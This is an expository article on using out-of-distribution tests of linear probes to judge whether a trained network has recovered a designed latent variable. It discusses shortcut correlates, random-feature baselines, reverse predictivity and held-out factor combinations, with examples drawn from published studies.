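# Out-of-distribution decoding as a test of whether a model has recovered a latent variable

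## What it means to recover a designed variable

Out-of-distribution decoding tests whether a trained machine-learning model has recovered a particular latent variable, a quantity that shaped the model's data without appearing in it directly. The experimenter fits a simple read-out, called a probe, to the model's internal activity on one set of inputs, then applies the probe unchanged to inputs that differ systematically from the first set. If the probe still gives the right value, some researchers count this as better evidence that the model has recovered the variable than accuracy on inputs like the first set. The test is easiest to run in an artificial world, where the experimenter chose the variable and knows its true value for every input.

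### The experiment

Suppose a program draws pictures that each show one figure on a grey background. The program sets the figure's shape (square or circle), colour (red or blue), size and position. These four settings are the factors of the world. The experimenter wants to know about shape, so shape is the designed variable, a latent variable that she built in and can look up for any picture.

Several public data sets work like this. dSprites contains small black-and-white images of basic shapes, Shapes3D shows an object in a coloured room, and MPI3D contains photographs of real objects on a robotic finger. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) tests models on all three. It writes the drawing program as a function, $x = g(y)$, where $y$ is the list of factor values and $x$ is the picture, and assumes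 that $g$ is injective, meaning that two different settings never produce the same picture. Without that assumption, some pictures would have no single right answer, such as a square so small that it looks like a circle.

The experimenter then trains a neural network on the pictures, with or without the shape labels, and freezes it when training ends. The frozen network is a fixed function, the encoder $h = f(x)$, which turns each picture $x$ into a vector of activations $h$, called the representation. This vector is often several hundred numbers long, and nothing marks which of them, if any, relate to shape.

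The probe is usually linear. It computes $Wh + b$, which gives one score for each shape, and predicts the shape with the highest score. The experimenter fits the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ on pictures labeled by shape. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare such probes to thermometers because they measure the network at some point without influencing it. Fitting a linear probe is also a convex problem, so the fitting procedure can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

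Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the model, the data used to train the model and the data used for probing. The two data sets can differ a lot. An encoder may have been trained on thousands of blue squares and the probe on none. Schott and colleagues exclude the test pictures from both data sets. Other experimenters use a large pretrained encoder, whose training data they do not control, and restrict only the probe's training data. In both cases, a test is "out of distribution" if its pictures are of a kind the probe was not trained on.

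Belinkov also asks what to compare a probe's score with. A common choice is the random-initialization baseline, the score of the same probe fitted to an untrained copy of the encoder. This baseline can be surprisingly strong. Alain and Bengio found that the random features of an untrained network reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2% on a standard set of handwritten digits.

### Three things "recovered" can mean

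Even if the probe names the right shape on nearly every picture, whether the encoder has recovered shape depends on what "recovered" means. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the ways neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists talk about representation into three levels: representations as information, as usable and as used. Applied to recovery, these levels give three standards of very different strength, called here presence, readability and use.

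Presence requires only that the activations carry information about shape, in whatever code. This requirement is so weak that the picture itself meets it, since the drawing program never gives two settings the same picture. Because the activations $h$ are computed from the picture $x$, the data processing inequality guarantees that $I(\text{shape}; h) \le I(\text{shape}; x)$, where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. By the standard of presence, then, raw pixels do at least as well as any encoder. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the same photograph. The dump holds at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph.

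Readability requires a layout that lets a simple probe recover the shape, whichever part of the world the picture comes from. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) defines this formally. It arranges all combinations of factor values in a grid, so two shapes and two colours give four cells. An encoder is linearly compositional if a single linear read-out (with offsets) gives the right value of every factor in every cell.

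A model's activations can determine a variable even when no single linear probe can read it. Suppose one activation is high for red squares and blue circles and low for blue squares and red circles, and another gives the colour. Together they determine the shape exactly. One linear probe could read shape from them for red figures, and another could for blue figures, but no single linear probe can do so across all four combinations of colour and shape.

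Uselis and colleagues add a stricter requirement they call transferability. A read-out trained in the ordinary way on some of the cells must be correct on all of them, for every valid choice of training cells. A linearly compositional encoder can fail this requirement, because training on a few cells may not find a read-out that works for the whole grid, even when one exists.

Uselis and colleagues insist on a linear probe because a powerful enough read-out could make any injective encoder look good simply by memorizing. Baker and colleagues use the linear probe as a stand-in for what the next stage of a brain or network could extract in one step. They acknowledge that it may be too strict, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, or too lenient, because real neurons connect to only some of their neighbours.

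The network uses the shape information if that information affects what it does next. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which a subject judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots. Many parts of the nervous system may carry information about the direction of some dots, but only the states that affect the judgement count as representations at this level. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation among its criteria for representing. The last of these fits naturally with use. If a circle produces a state that normally leads the network to answer "square", and the network answers "square", it makes sense to call the state mistaken.

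A probe may be able to read a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. In synthetic tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode properties incidentally, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to what a model relies on for its task. Belinkov describes a study in which Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties from a language model's activations by repeatedly fitting linear probes and projecting out what each one found. Removing properties that a probe could read well did not always reduce the model's performance much.

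A probe score measures how well a variable can be read from a model's activations. Baker and colleagues treat linear decoding as a standard analysis of the usable level, but it cannot show whether the system uses what the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the inner mechanisms of networks, likewise treats high probe accuracy as evidence that a property is decodable and leaves open whether the model depends on it. A low score does not show that the information is absent, since the activations may encode it in another format.

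An ordinary probe score is not enough to show even that a variable is readable from the activations, because it covers only pictures like those the probe was trained on, and the standard requires a probe that works everywhere. Out-of-distribution decoding is meant to close that gap by testing the probe on different kinds of pictures. It does not show whether the model uses the variable. Testing that requires intervening on the activations and observing the output.

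The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different learners converge on the same abstractions. Researchers who study this need a criterion of this kind, because they have to establish that a learner has an abstraction before they can compare that learner with another. If a probe for shape can score well by using colour, they could conclude that two encoders both represent shape when one represents only colour.

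### Familiar data and shifted data

In-distribution accuracy is the probe's score on fresh pictures that the program draws in the same way as the probe's training pictures. The harder tests change something on purpose:

- A test on held-out combinations uses pairings of factor values that the probe never met in training, although it met each value singly, such as blue squares and red circles after training on red squares and blue circles.
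- A test on extrapolated values takes some factor outside the range that the training pictures covered, for instance by drawing figures larger than any of them.
- A test in a changed environment keeps the designed variable but alters the rendering, a physical parameter of the world or the pattern of correlations, as when the program draws the same squares and circles as chalk outlines.

The probe stays as it was in all of these. Refitting it on the new pictures would only measure in-distribution accuracy over again.

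Held-out combinations and extrapolated values change only the settings given to the drawing program $g$. The program itself stays the same, so Schott and colleagues call it an invariant mechanism. They do not split their data by shape, because shapes have no natural order along which to extrapolate. In the world of squares and circles, the experimenter would extrapolate size and still use the probe to decode shape.

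A changed environment may also alter the drawing program. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) introduces a benchmark with two drawing styles that share a layout of 32 numbers per scene. The same numbers set the positions of four people and two animals in both styles, but the animals are a dolphin and a turtle in the first and two horses in the second. Researchers can train a position probe on the first style and test it on the second.

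### The argument for the test

All these tests are meant to detect a shortcut correlate, a different quantity that agrees with the designed variable in the training data, so that a probe can read it instead. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the same problem in a whole network. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures of the same sort but fell to chance when position no longer predicted the answer, because it had relied on position. Classifying by shape would also have fitted the training pictures, as would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test on data of the same sort can distinguish between these rules.

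A probe is a small classifier, so it can also learn a shortcut. If a shape probe trains only on red squares and blue circles, it can get a perfect in-distribution score by reading colour. That probe would then misclassify every blue square and red circle, and it would get about half of the pictures right if their colours were random.

This also happens outside toy worlds. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted probes for 148 everyday concepts to a standard image network. For each concept, they then collected pictures that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing it, and trained a second probe to pick out pictures like those. The second probes were trained without any examples of their concept, but they still averaged 74% accuracy at detecting it, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for chance.

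The argument for testing under a shift has three premises:

1. A probe that reads a shortcut fails once the shortcut is broken.
2. The shift breaks every shortcut that was available.
3. A probe that reads the variable itself survives the shift.

Suppose a probe did well on familiar pictures by reading either shape or some shortcut. If it was reading a shortcut, the shift broke that shortcut (premise 2), so the probe fails (premise 1). A probe that passes was therefore reading shape, which means the encoder recovered shape in a form the probe could read. A probe that fails was not reading shape, because a probe that reads shape survives the shift (premise 3). Concluding that the encoder did not recover shape also requires assuming that fitting would have found shape if it had been there in readable form. Advocates of the test usually include this assumption in premise 3.

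In practice, one probe can draw on shape and colour at once. Its score then drops part of the way, and the experimenter has to decide how large a drop counts as failure.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute because it is close to a definition of reading a shortcut. Premises 2 and 3 are contested. Premise 2 could fail if a correlate that the experimenter never thought of remains after the shift, and premise 3 could fail if a fitted probe makes errors on new data even though the encoder still represents the variable.

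In published work, researchers tend to rely on premise 3 and to be more cautious about premise 2. Schott and colleagues say that a model that has learned the true mechanism should generalize to their test pictures, and they cite earlier studies that used correct generalization as a necessary condition. Kutluozen and colleagues also expect a representation that genuinely encodes a factor to support new combinations and extrapolation. But they treat transfer across conditions as only a necessary condition for the strictly linear kind of representation they define, so a low score rules out that kind of representation, while a high score does not establish it.

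## How a probe can score well on familiar data without recovery

A probe can score well in distribution even if the encoder did not learn the designed variable in training. The encoder's features may be so rich that a weighted sum of them can match almost any smooth quantity, which can happen even when the network is untrained and the data contain no correlations. Or the probe may read a shortcut, which is a different quantity that correlates with the variable. An artificial world can contain such a correlation even if its designer draws every factor independently.

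### Reading a variable from random features

Kutluozen and colleagues state the first problem as a proposition about random features, which are activations computed from the input with random, untrained parameters. With enough of these features, a linear probe can approximate any sufficiently smooth latent variable to any desired accuracy.

Suppose the world has $k$ latents, which form the vector $z(x)$ for input $x$, and the network has $d$ activations. Up to a common scaling factor, each activation is a function $\psi_\omega(x)$ whose parameters $\omega$ come from an independent random draw, and no activation exceeds $K$ in size. These functions define a kernel, $\kappa(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_\omega[\psi_\omega(x)\,\psi_\omega(x')]$, which measures how similarly they respond to two inputs. Every kernel comes with a space of functions (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space) and a norm, which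 tends to be larger for functions that vary more intricately. The proposition requires each latent to lie in this space with norm at most $R$. Choose an acceptable error $\epsilon$ and an acceptable probability of failure $\delta$. If

$$d \ge \frac{kK^2R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ there is a matrix $W$ for which $\mathbb{E}_x\|W f_{\text{rand}}(x) - z(x)\|^2 \le \epsilon$, where $f_{\text{rand}}(x)$ is the vector of activations. With two latents, $K = R = 1$, an error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, 4,000 activations are enough.

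The proof constructs the probe using the fact that any function in the space is a weighted average of the random functions, $z_j(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega[\beta_j(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)]$. A network with $d$ random activations provides $d$ independent draws of these functions, so the probe weights each activation by its $\beta_j$ and averages the results. Because the draws are independent, the expected squared error of this average is at most $K^2R^2/d$ for each latent and $kK^2R^2/d$ for all of them together. Markov's inequality then bounds the error for most draws of the network.

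The proposition guarantees only that a good probe exists. An experimenter still has to find it from a limited number of labeled pictures, and decoding a variable that depends on the input in a very complicated way may require an impractical number of activations.

To see what happens at ordinary sizes, Kutluozen and colleagues simulated a world with two latents, drawn uniformly from the square $[-1,1]^2$. A fixed random map, the Fourier lift, turns each pair into 256 numbers of the form $\cos(w_j \cdot z + b_j)$. The lift is so nonlinear that a linear function of the latents explains only about 25% of the variance in these numbers, which are the input to a two-layer network with 4 to 1,024 activations. The researchers left one version of the network at its random starting weights and trained two others, each jointly with a linear read-out, to output the latents. They trained one of these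 two with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean. The ordinary probe score is the forward $R^2$, which measures how well the probe predicts latents from activations. For the random network, it rises smoothly with width and is close to 1 by a width of about 100. Beyond that width, forward $R^2$ can't distinguish the random network from the trained ones.

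To measure out-of-distribution performance, Kutluozen and colleagues fitted the probe only on points less than 0.8 from the centre of the square, which make up about half of its area, and tested it on the rest. The trained networks scored close to 1 at every width. The random network did worse at small and moderate widths and approached their scores only at large ones. So this shift distinguishes random features from trained ones, but less clearly as the network gets wider.

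### Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration

Kutluozen and colleagues also use two measures that describe the activations as a whole. Reverse predictivity is the share of the variance in the activations $f(x)$ that a linear function of the latents explains:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(\hat f_i)}{\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(f_i)},$$

where $f_i$ is the $i$-th activation and $\hat f_i$ is the best prediction of it by a linear function of the latents. Suppose two independent latents occupy one activation each, and 98 other activations with the same variance carry something uncorrelated with them. A forward probe can then be perfect, but the reverse $R^2$ is only 2/100.

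Reverse $R^2$ also has a ceiling. If $r$ of the latents are linearly independent, a linear function of them can span at most $r$ directions of the activation space, so it can explain at most the variance in the $r$ directions where activations vary most. Kutluozen and colleagues also report the score as a fraction of this ceiling, which makes encoders easier to compare.

Spectral concentration measures whether the directions in which the activations vary most are linear functions of the latents. It does not measure how much variance the latents carry. The experimenter takes these directions (the first $r$ principal components of the activations), rescales each to the same variance, and computes reverse $R^2$ on the result. A score of 1 means that the latents fully explain these directions.

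At a width of 1,024, the simulation gave these scores:

| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Spectral concentration | Out-of-distribution $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | about 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | about 1 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Reverse $R^2$ separates the random network from the trained ones most clearly. In theory, it should approach 0 for a very wide random network, but it levelled off near 0.2. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this to finite networks not quite meeting the theory's assumptions. Spectral concentration is less reliable at this size because the random network's score rises with width, from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024.

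The two trained networks decode the latents equally well but differ in reverse $R^2$. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest this is because reading a latent from a weak direction takes large read-out weights, so weight decay, which penalizes large weights, pushes the latents into strong directions. In the network with weight decay, the top two directions held 99.6% of the variance, compared with about 25% in the random network. Pretrained vision models fell between these extremes on SVG-World, the paper's benchmark with two drawing styles.

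A network can have a low reverse score for a variable it has learned. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two independent properties of a string of 32 bits. The easy property was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network reached perfect accuracy on new strings for both, but the easy property explained far more of the variance in its last hidden layer. A plot of the top two principal components showed two clusters that differed only in the easy property. When the network was trained on the hard property first, the gap in variance explained narrowed but did not close.

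A reverse score can also be high without any learning. On 3D Shapes (the data set of objects in a coloured room), Kutluozen and colleagues got a reverse $R^2$ of 0.84 from raw pixels, because a few simple factors account for most of the variation between pictures. Forward scores need a baseline too. On the same data set, a linear probe scored 0.96 on the pretrained vision model DINOv3, 0.96 on a randomly initialized copy, and nearly 1.00 on the pixels. All of these factors are readable from DINOv3, but the score is not evidence that training made them readable.

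### What a shortcut does to the score

Suppose the designed variable $v$ is binary and balanced, so half the pictures show squares and half show circles. A shortcut $s$, such as colour, agrees with it in 95% of cases. A probe that reads only $s$ is right exactly when $s$ and $v$ agree, so its score is $P(s = v)$:

- On fresh pictures from the same source, it scores 95%.
- If colour and shape are independent, it scores 50%, because $P(s=v) = \tfrac12 P(s=1) + \tfrac12 P(s=0) = \tfrac12$, however common each colour is.
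- If the agreement is reversed, so that the colour matches in only 5% of cases, it scores 5%.

The middle figure depends on how evenly the shapes and colors are split. If 90% of the pictures were squares and, independently, 90% were red, the same probe would score 82% ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$) without reading shape.

The reversed test is often more informative than the independent one. A score of 50% on the independent test could mean that the probe reads colour or that it fails completely on the new pictures. A score of 5% on the reversed test is hard to get by accident, because the probe has to track something systematically opposed to the right answer.

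An experimenter who already suspects that a probe reads colour instead of shape can check using ordinary test pictures. If colour matches shape in 95% of them, about 50 in 1,000 will have the "wrong" colour, and a probe that reads colour will get all of those wrong. Its overall accuracy of 95% doesn't show that the errors are concentrated there. If colour and shape agree in every picture, the experimenter has no conflicting cases to check.

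Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, describe the general case as a family of data distributions that differ only in how the shortcut depends on the variable. In the notation used here,

$$p_D(v, s, x) = p(v)\;p_D(s \mid v)\;p(x \mid v, s).$$

The subscript $D$ marks the only part that changes between members of the family. Each shape's frequency stays the same, and so does the way the program draws a picture with a given shape and colour. Puli and colleagues prove for one such family that when the relation is reversed, the predictor that was best under the original relation does worse than one that ignores the input.

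They also show how to simulate independence from correlated data by weighting each example by $p(v)/p(v \mid s)$. In the 95% case, a picture whose colour and shape agree gets a weight of $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.53$, and a conflicting picture gets $0.5/0.05 = 10$. The colour-reading probe's weighted score is then $0.95 \times 0.53 \approx 50\%$, the score it would get if colour and shape were independent. The method needs some conflicting pictures, and if there are only a few, the weighted score depends heavily on them.

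If the shortcut $s$ is independent of the variable $v$, a probe gains nothing by reading $s$ alone, but it can still learn to use a feature that mixes the two. In an example from Puli and colleagues, one input is roughly the sum $v + s$, with both quantities continuous. When $v$ and $s$ are independent, this sum rises with $v$, so it helps to predict $v$. If $s$ instead becomes about $-2v$, the sum becomes about $-v$ and falls as $v$ rises. A probe fitted on perfectly independent factors can therefore fail when a new correlation appears.

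### Where shortcuts come from in an artificial world

A shortcut can enter a synthetic data set when the program chooses the factor values, draws the picture, or computes the label, and each of these steps needs a different check.

The most obvious source is a sampler that draws two factors jointly. Sometimes this is deliberate. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, wanted to know how autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a few numbers and redraw it from them, cope with correlated factors. They drew pairs of factors $c_1$ and $c_2$ from

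$$p(c_1, c_2) \propto e^{-u^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad u = c_1 - \alpha c_2,$$

so that $u$ is usually small and the pair stays close to a line. The constant $\alpha$ matches the ranges of the two factors, and a smaller $\sigma$ makes the correlation stronger. In one version, large objects in the coloured room always appeared at large viewing angles.

The experimenter can audit a joint sampler using only the recorded factor values, without the pictures. The experimenter counts how often each pair of values occurs together and compares the counts with what independence predicts. Checking pairs is not enough, because colour could be independent of shape and of position separately but match shape whenever the figure is on the left. A more thorough check is to train a flexible classifier to predict the designed variable from all the other factors. If the classifier does better than chance on new records,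 the sampler has made the variable statistically dependent on the other factors. The experimenter can then redraw the factors independently or reweight the examples.

The second source is the renderer, the part of the program that draws the picture. Suppose the designed variable is an object's size, and the sampler chooses size independently of everything else. The renderer still uses more pixels for larger objects, so if every object of a given shape is at the same distance from the camera, a probe can score perfectly by counting object pixels. This doesn't appear in the table of factor values, because pixel count isn't a factor. Similarly, in the world of squares and circles, a circle covers only about 79% ($\pi/4$) of the pixels of a square of the same width, so pixel count partly predicts shape even if the sampler is flawless.

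To audit the renderer, the experimenter has to start from the finished pictures, measure simple properties such as pixel count, average brightness and edge length, and fit a classifier to predict the designed variable from those alone. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on whether probes can detect that a language model has seen benchmark questions in training, requires a similar control, using the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of items. It also requires a control with randomized labels, which shows how well a probe can fit arbitrary labels. Randomized labels would not reveal that the pixel-count probe relies on pixel count, because pixel count really does predict size.

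If the surface classifier does well, the experimenter can build pairs of pictures in which the objects differ in size but cover the same number of pixels. For example, one object can be twice as large as the other and twice as far away. A probe that counts pixels will give both objects the same size.

The third source is the formula for the designed variable, when the program computes that variable from other factors. Suppose the variable is whether a figure is cut off by either side of the frame, which depends on the figure's position and size. The frame has width 1, and the figures move left and right with their centres spread evenly across it. If half the figures extend 0.1 to each side of their centre and half extend 0.2, the rule "cut off if the centre is within 0.1 of either side of the frame" is right 90% of the time, even though it ignores size. Always answering "not cut off" would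 be right 70% of the time.

Independent sampling cannot fix this, because position is part of the variable's definition. The experimenter can instead change the picture in ways that provably leave the variable unchanged and check whether the prediction changes. In the frame example, she could move a figure towards the edge and shrink it just enough to keep it inside.

In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) ran an audit like this on a standard collection of synthetic optimization problems. Their models predict how likely one search algorithm is to beat another on a given problem from numerical features of the problem's landscape of values. Both algorithms use only the order of the values, that is, which of two points is better, so stretching the values without changing their order leaves the target unchanged. Tanaka and colleagues call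 the audit the Rubber Ruler Test because it is like measuring the landscape with a ruler that stretches unevenly.

A model that used all 59 features had an $R^2$ of 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model limited to features that stretching can't affect scored 0.45 on both. When Tanaka and colleagues computed the features from ranks instead of values, the score stayed at 0.66. Testing only on the original problems would have led to the wrong choice, because the rank-based features scored lower there than the full set of value-based features. These models use hand-made features rather than a network's activations, but a probe could be tested the same way.

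The audit works only if the change cannot affect the target. Tanaka and colleagues also studied algorithms that use the values themselves. Stretching the values changes how these algorithms perform, so a drop in the score could just mean that the model failed to follow a real change in performance.

### Shortcuts that the probe learns

When a probe predicts shape from colour, the encoder may have lost the shape information, or it may still represent shape well. In the second case, the shortcut is in the probe, not the encoder.

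Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use a correlate of the variable it is meant to detect, even under very favourable conditions. They assume that the variable and the correlate sit in separate activations, and that the variable's activations alone are enough for a perfect linear probe. A max-margin probe places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. If the correlate also separates the examples nearest the boundary of a probe that uses only the variable's activations, the max-margin probe gives the correlate some weight, although this doesn't improve accuracy.

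For example, suppose one activation is $+1$ for squares and $-1$ for circles, and another is $+2$ for red and $-2$ for blue. A probe is trained to classify shape on data that contain only red squares, at $(1, 2)$, and blue circles, at $(-1, -2)$. A probe that uses shape alone has weights $(1, 0)$, and its boundary is 1 unit from the nearest example. Weights proportional to $(1, 2)$ increase that distance to $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, so a max-margin probe has these weights instead. A blue square, at $(1, -2)$, then scores $1 - 4 = -3$, and the probe labels it a circle. Shape has its own activation in the encoder, but colour determines the probe's label because the colour activation has the larger scale.

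Lampinen and colleagues found that easy features take up more of the variance in a model's representations. If an encoder represents an easy and a hard variable equally accurately but the easy one more strongly, a probe for the hard variable may use the easy one as a shortcut wherever the two agree.

In this example, a few blue squares and red circles in the training data would fix the problem, because the widest margin would then come from shape alone. Such pictures are not always enough, because the result of Kumar and colleagues concerns only the examples nearest the boundary. The probe can still use colour if the conflicting pictures lie further away.

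Ordinary probes are often fitted to data that many different probes would fit equally well, so the fitting procedure determines which one the experimenter gets. The probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted to an image network had only 50 positive and 50 negative examples and far more activations than examples, and all 148 concepts were perfectly separable in the training data. The second probes in that study, trained without any examples of their concept, pointed in much the same direction as the ordinary ones. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Probes for the related concepts "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of only 0.44.

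The same bias affects whole networks. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that classifiers trained with the standard loss favour wide margins, and so use spurious features even when these are less predictive than the real one.

To find out whether a shortcut lies in the encoder or the probe, the experimenter can keep the encoder fixed and fit a second probe on pictures in which the variable and the correlate are independent. If the second probe does well on every combination, the encoder kept the variable and the shortcut was in the first probe. If it does badly, the encoder doesn't hold the variable in a form that a linear probe can read. The second probe's score doesn't measure transfer.

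The autoencoders of Träuble and colleagues show that a model can fall between recovering latent variables and failing to. When size and viewing angle were strongly correlated in training, the autoencoders tended to mix them. One number encoded how far both increased together, and another encoded departures from that pattern. On a score of how hard two factors are to separate, this pair averaged 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for uncorrelated pairs. But a linear correction fitted with 100 labeled examples lowered the score to 0.17. The encoders had learned the correlation but kept much of the information needed to separate the two factors.

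### Shortcuts that the encoder learns

Other encoders lose more of the variable. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures in which ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours could vary separately. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, a probe could read colour almost perfectly from the trained network and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was even harder to read than before training. When shape and texture were the two predictors, the probe read shape better than texture. In both cases, the feature that was easier to read after training had also been easier to read from the untrained network.

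A network can also rely on an easy feature when a harder one is more reliable. In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on strings of bits that contained two clues to the label. The easy clue needed only a linear calculation, while the hard clue needed a nonlinear one and was right 90% of the time. The network relied more on the easy clue even when that clue was right only 80% of the time. Once the network stopped using the hard clue, nonlinear probes couldn't recover it much better than linear ones, so fitting a better probe would not have helped.

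Later work distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can learn to extract it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes measuring availability in realistic data by how closely a feature aligns with the dominant patterns of the neural tangent kernel. This kernel describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Networks learn closely aligned features fastest.

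The preference for easy features also depends on how much data the network gets. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) built data sets from parity features. To extract a parity feature, a network has to identify which bits in a string count and whether their sum is odd, so longer strings make the feature less available. When the data contained two features, both a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and a simpler multilayer network learned to use the better one in every setting, provided they had at least 80,000 training examples. Hermann and Lampinen trained their bit-string networks on 256 examples, so some of the preference they found may reflect scarce data.

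But more data did not always help. When Paren combined one perfect feature with five weak ones, each right 60% of the time, the transformer failed to learn the perfect feature with any amount of data if that feature was complex enough.

In all these experiments, one feature was easier or more reliable than the other. Networks can also differ when two rules fit the training data perfectly. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Under one rule, a string is acceptable if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The other rule also requires the brackets to nest properly, so no bracket closes before it has opened. Both rules fit every training example because Li and colleagues left out all strings that satisfy only the first, such as a closing bracket followed by an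 opening one.

All 270 transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of the familiar kind, a score Li and colleagues treat as perfect. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings of the missing kind. One group accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule requires, and another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires. Single-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. For networks with two or three layers, the outcome depended on weight decay and on chance differences between training runs.

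A third group of networks used a third rule, accepting a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket. They can't have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the unacceptable ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar data. It appeared only in single-layer networks trained without weight decay, which fits this explanation. These networks also make a failed test harder to interpret, because they suggest that a network's behaviour on new data may come from a mechanism that has no visible effect on familiar data.

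Accuracy on familiar strings did not help predict which rule a network would follow on new ones, but the network's internal activity did. On familiar strings, some networks had attention heads (components that control which symbols the network draws on) that tracked how deeply each bracket was nested. These networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. However, when Li and colleagues disabled the heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the rule rather than producing it.

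## Testing on held-out combinations of factors

A test on held-out combinations can reveal that a probe relies on a shortcut only if the shortcut gives the wrong answer on some of those combinations. The number of shortcuts the test can detect therefore depends on which combinations the experimenter holds out.

### The factor grid and ways to split it

With $k$ factors of $n$ values each, the grid of all combinations has $n^k$ cells. The experimenter trains the probe on some cells and tests it on others. Depending on which cells are left out, the training set can have a correlation between factors that the full grid doesn't have.

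The smallest change is to leave one combination out of training. Suppose a probe for shape is trained on red squares, red circles and blue circles, then tested on blue squares. Colour alone can't produce a good training score, because it doesn't separate red squares from red circles. But an activation that is high only for red squares separates the shapes perfectly in training. It is low for blue squares, so a probe that relies on it classifies them as circles. This split reveals probes that detect one combination instead of shape. The test is easier in a larger grid. With ten shapes and ten colours, a training set that omits one combination still includes every shape in at least nine colours.

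Leaving out a whole block makes colour informative about shape. If five of the ten shapes never appear in five of the colours, each of those colours rules out half the shapes in training. A probe that has learned this will fail in the missing block. In the extreme case, the experimenter also leaves out the opposite block, so colour shows which half of the shapes a figure belongs to. With two shapes and two colours, only red squares and blue circles remain, as in the earlier example.

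A random split keeps a random share of the factor combinations for training, such as the 70% used by Schott and colleagues. This catches probes that have memorized particular combinations. But it leaves any two factors almost independent in training, so it rarely creates a shortcut from one factor to another and provides little evidence about whether the probe would avoid one.

In an anchor split, the training set consists of one cell and every cell that differs from it in exactly one factor. With four factors of two values each, it might contain a small red square on the left and four variants of that figure: one circular, one blue, one large, and one on the right. That is 5 of 16 cells, and with ten such factors it would be 11 of 1,024. Every blue or large figure in this training set is a square, so a probe may treat blueness and largeness as weak evidence for a square. Testing the probe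 on large blue circles would reveal this mistake.

None of these splits removes a shortcut that follows from the designed variable itself. For example, pixel count still partly predicts shape no matter how the experimenter recombines shape with colour and position.

### Cross-condition generalization performance

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode variables from recorded neurons. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) use cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), which measures how well a decoder works in conditions left out of its training. They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The correct response to each image depended on which of two contexts the experimenters had set. The context switched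 without warning every 50 to 70 trials, and the images did not reveal it, so the monkeys had to infer it from the outcomes of recent trials.

Four images in two contexts make eight conditions. Ordinary cross-validation trains the decoder on trials from all eight and tests it on other trials from the same eight. To compute CCGP for context, Bernardi and colleagues trained the decoder on three of the four conditions in each context and tested it on the remaining two. They averaged the results over every choice of held-out conditions.

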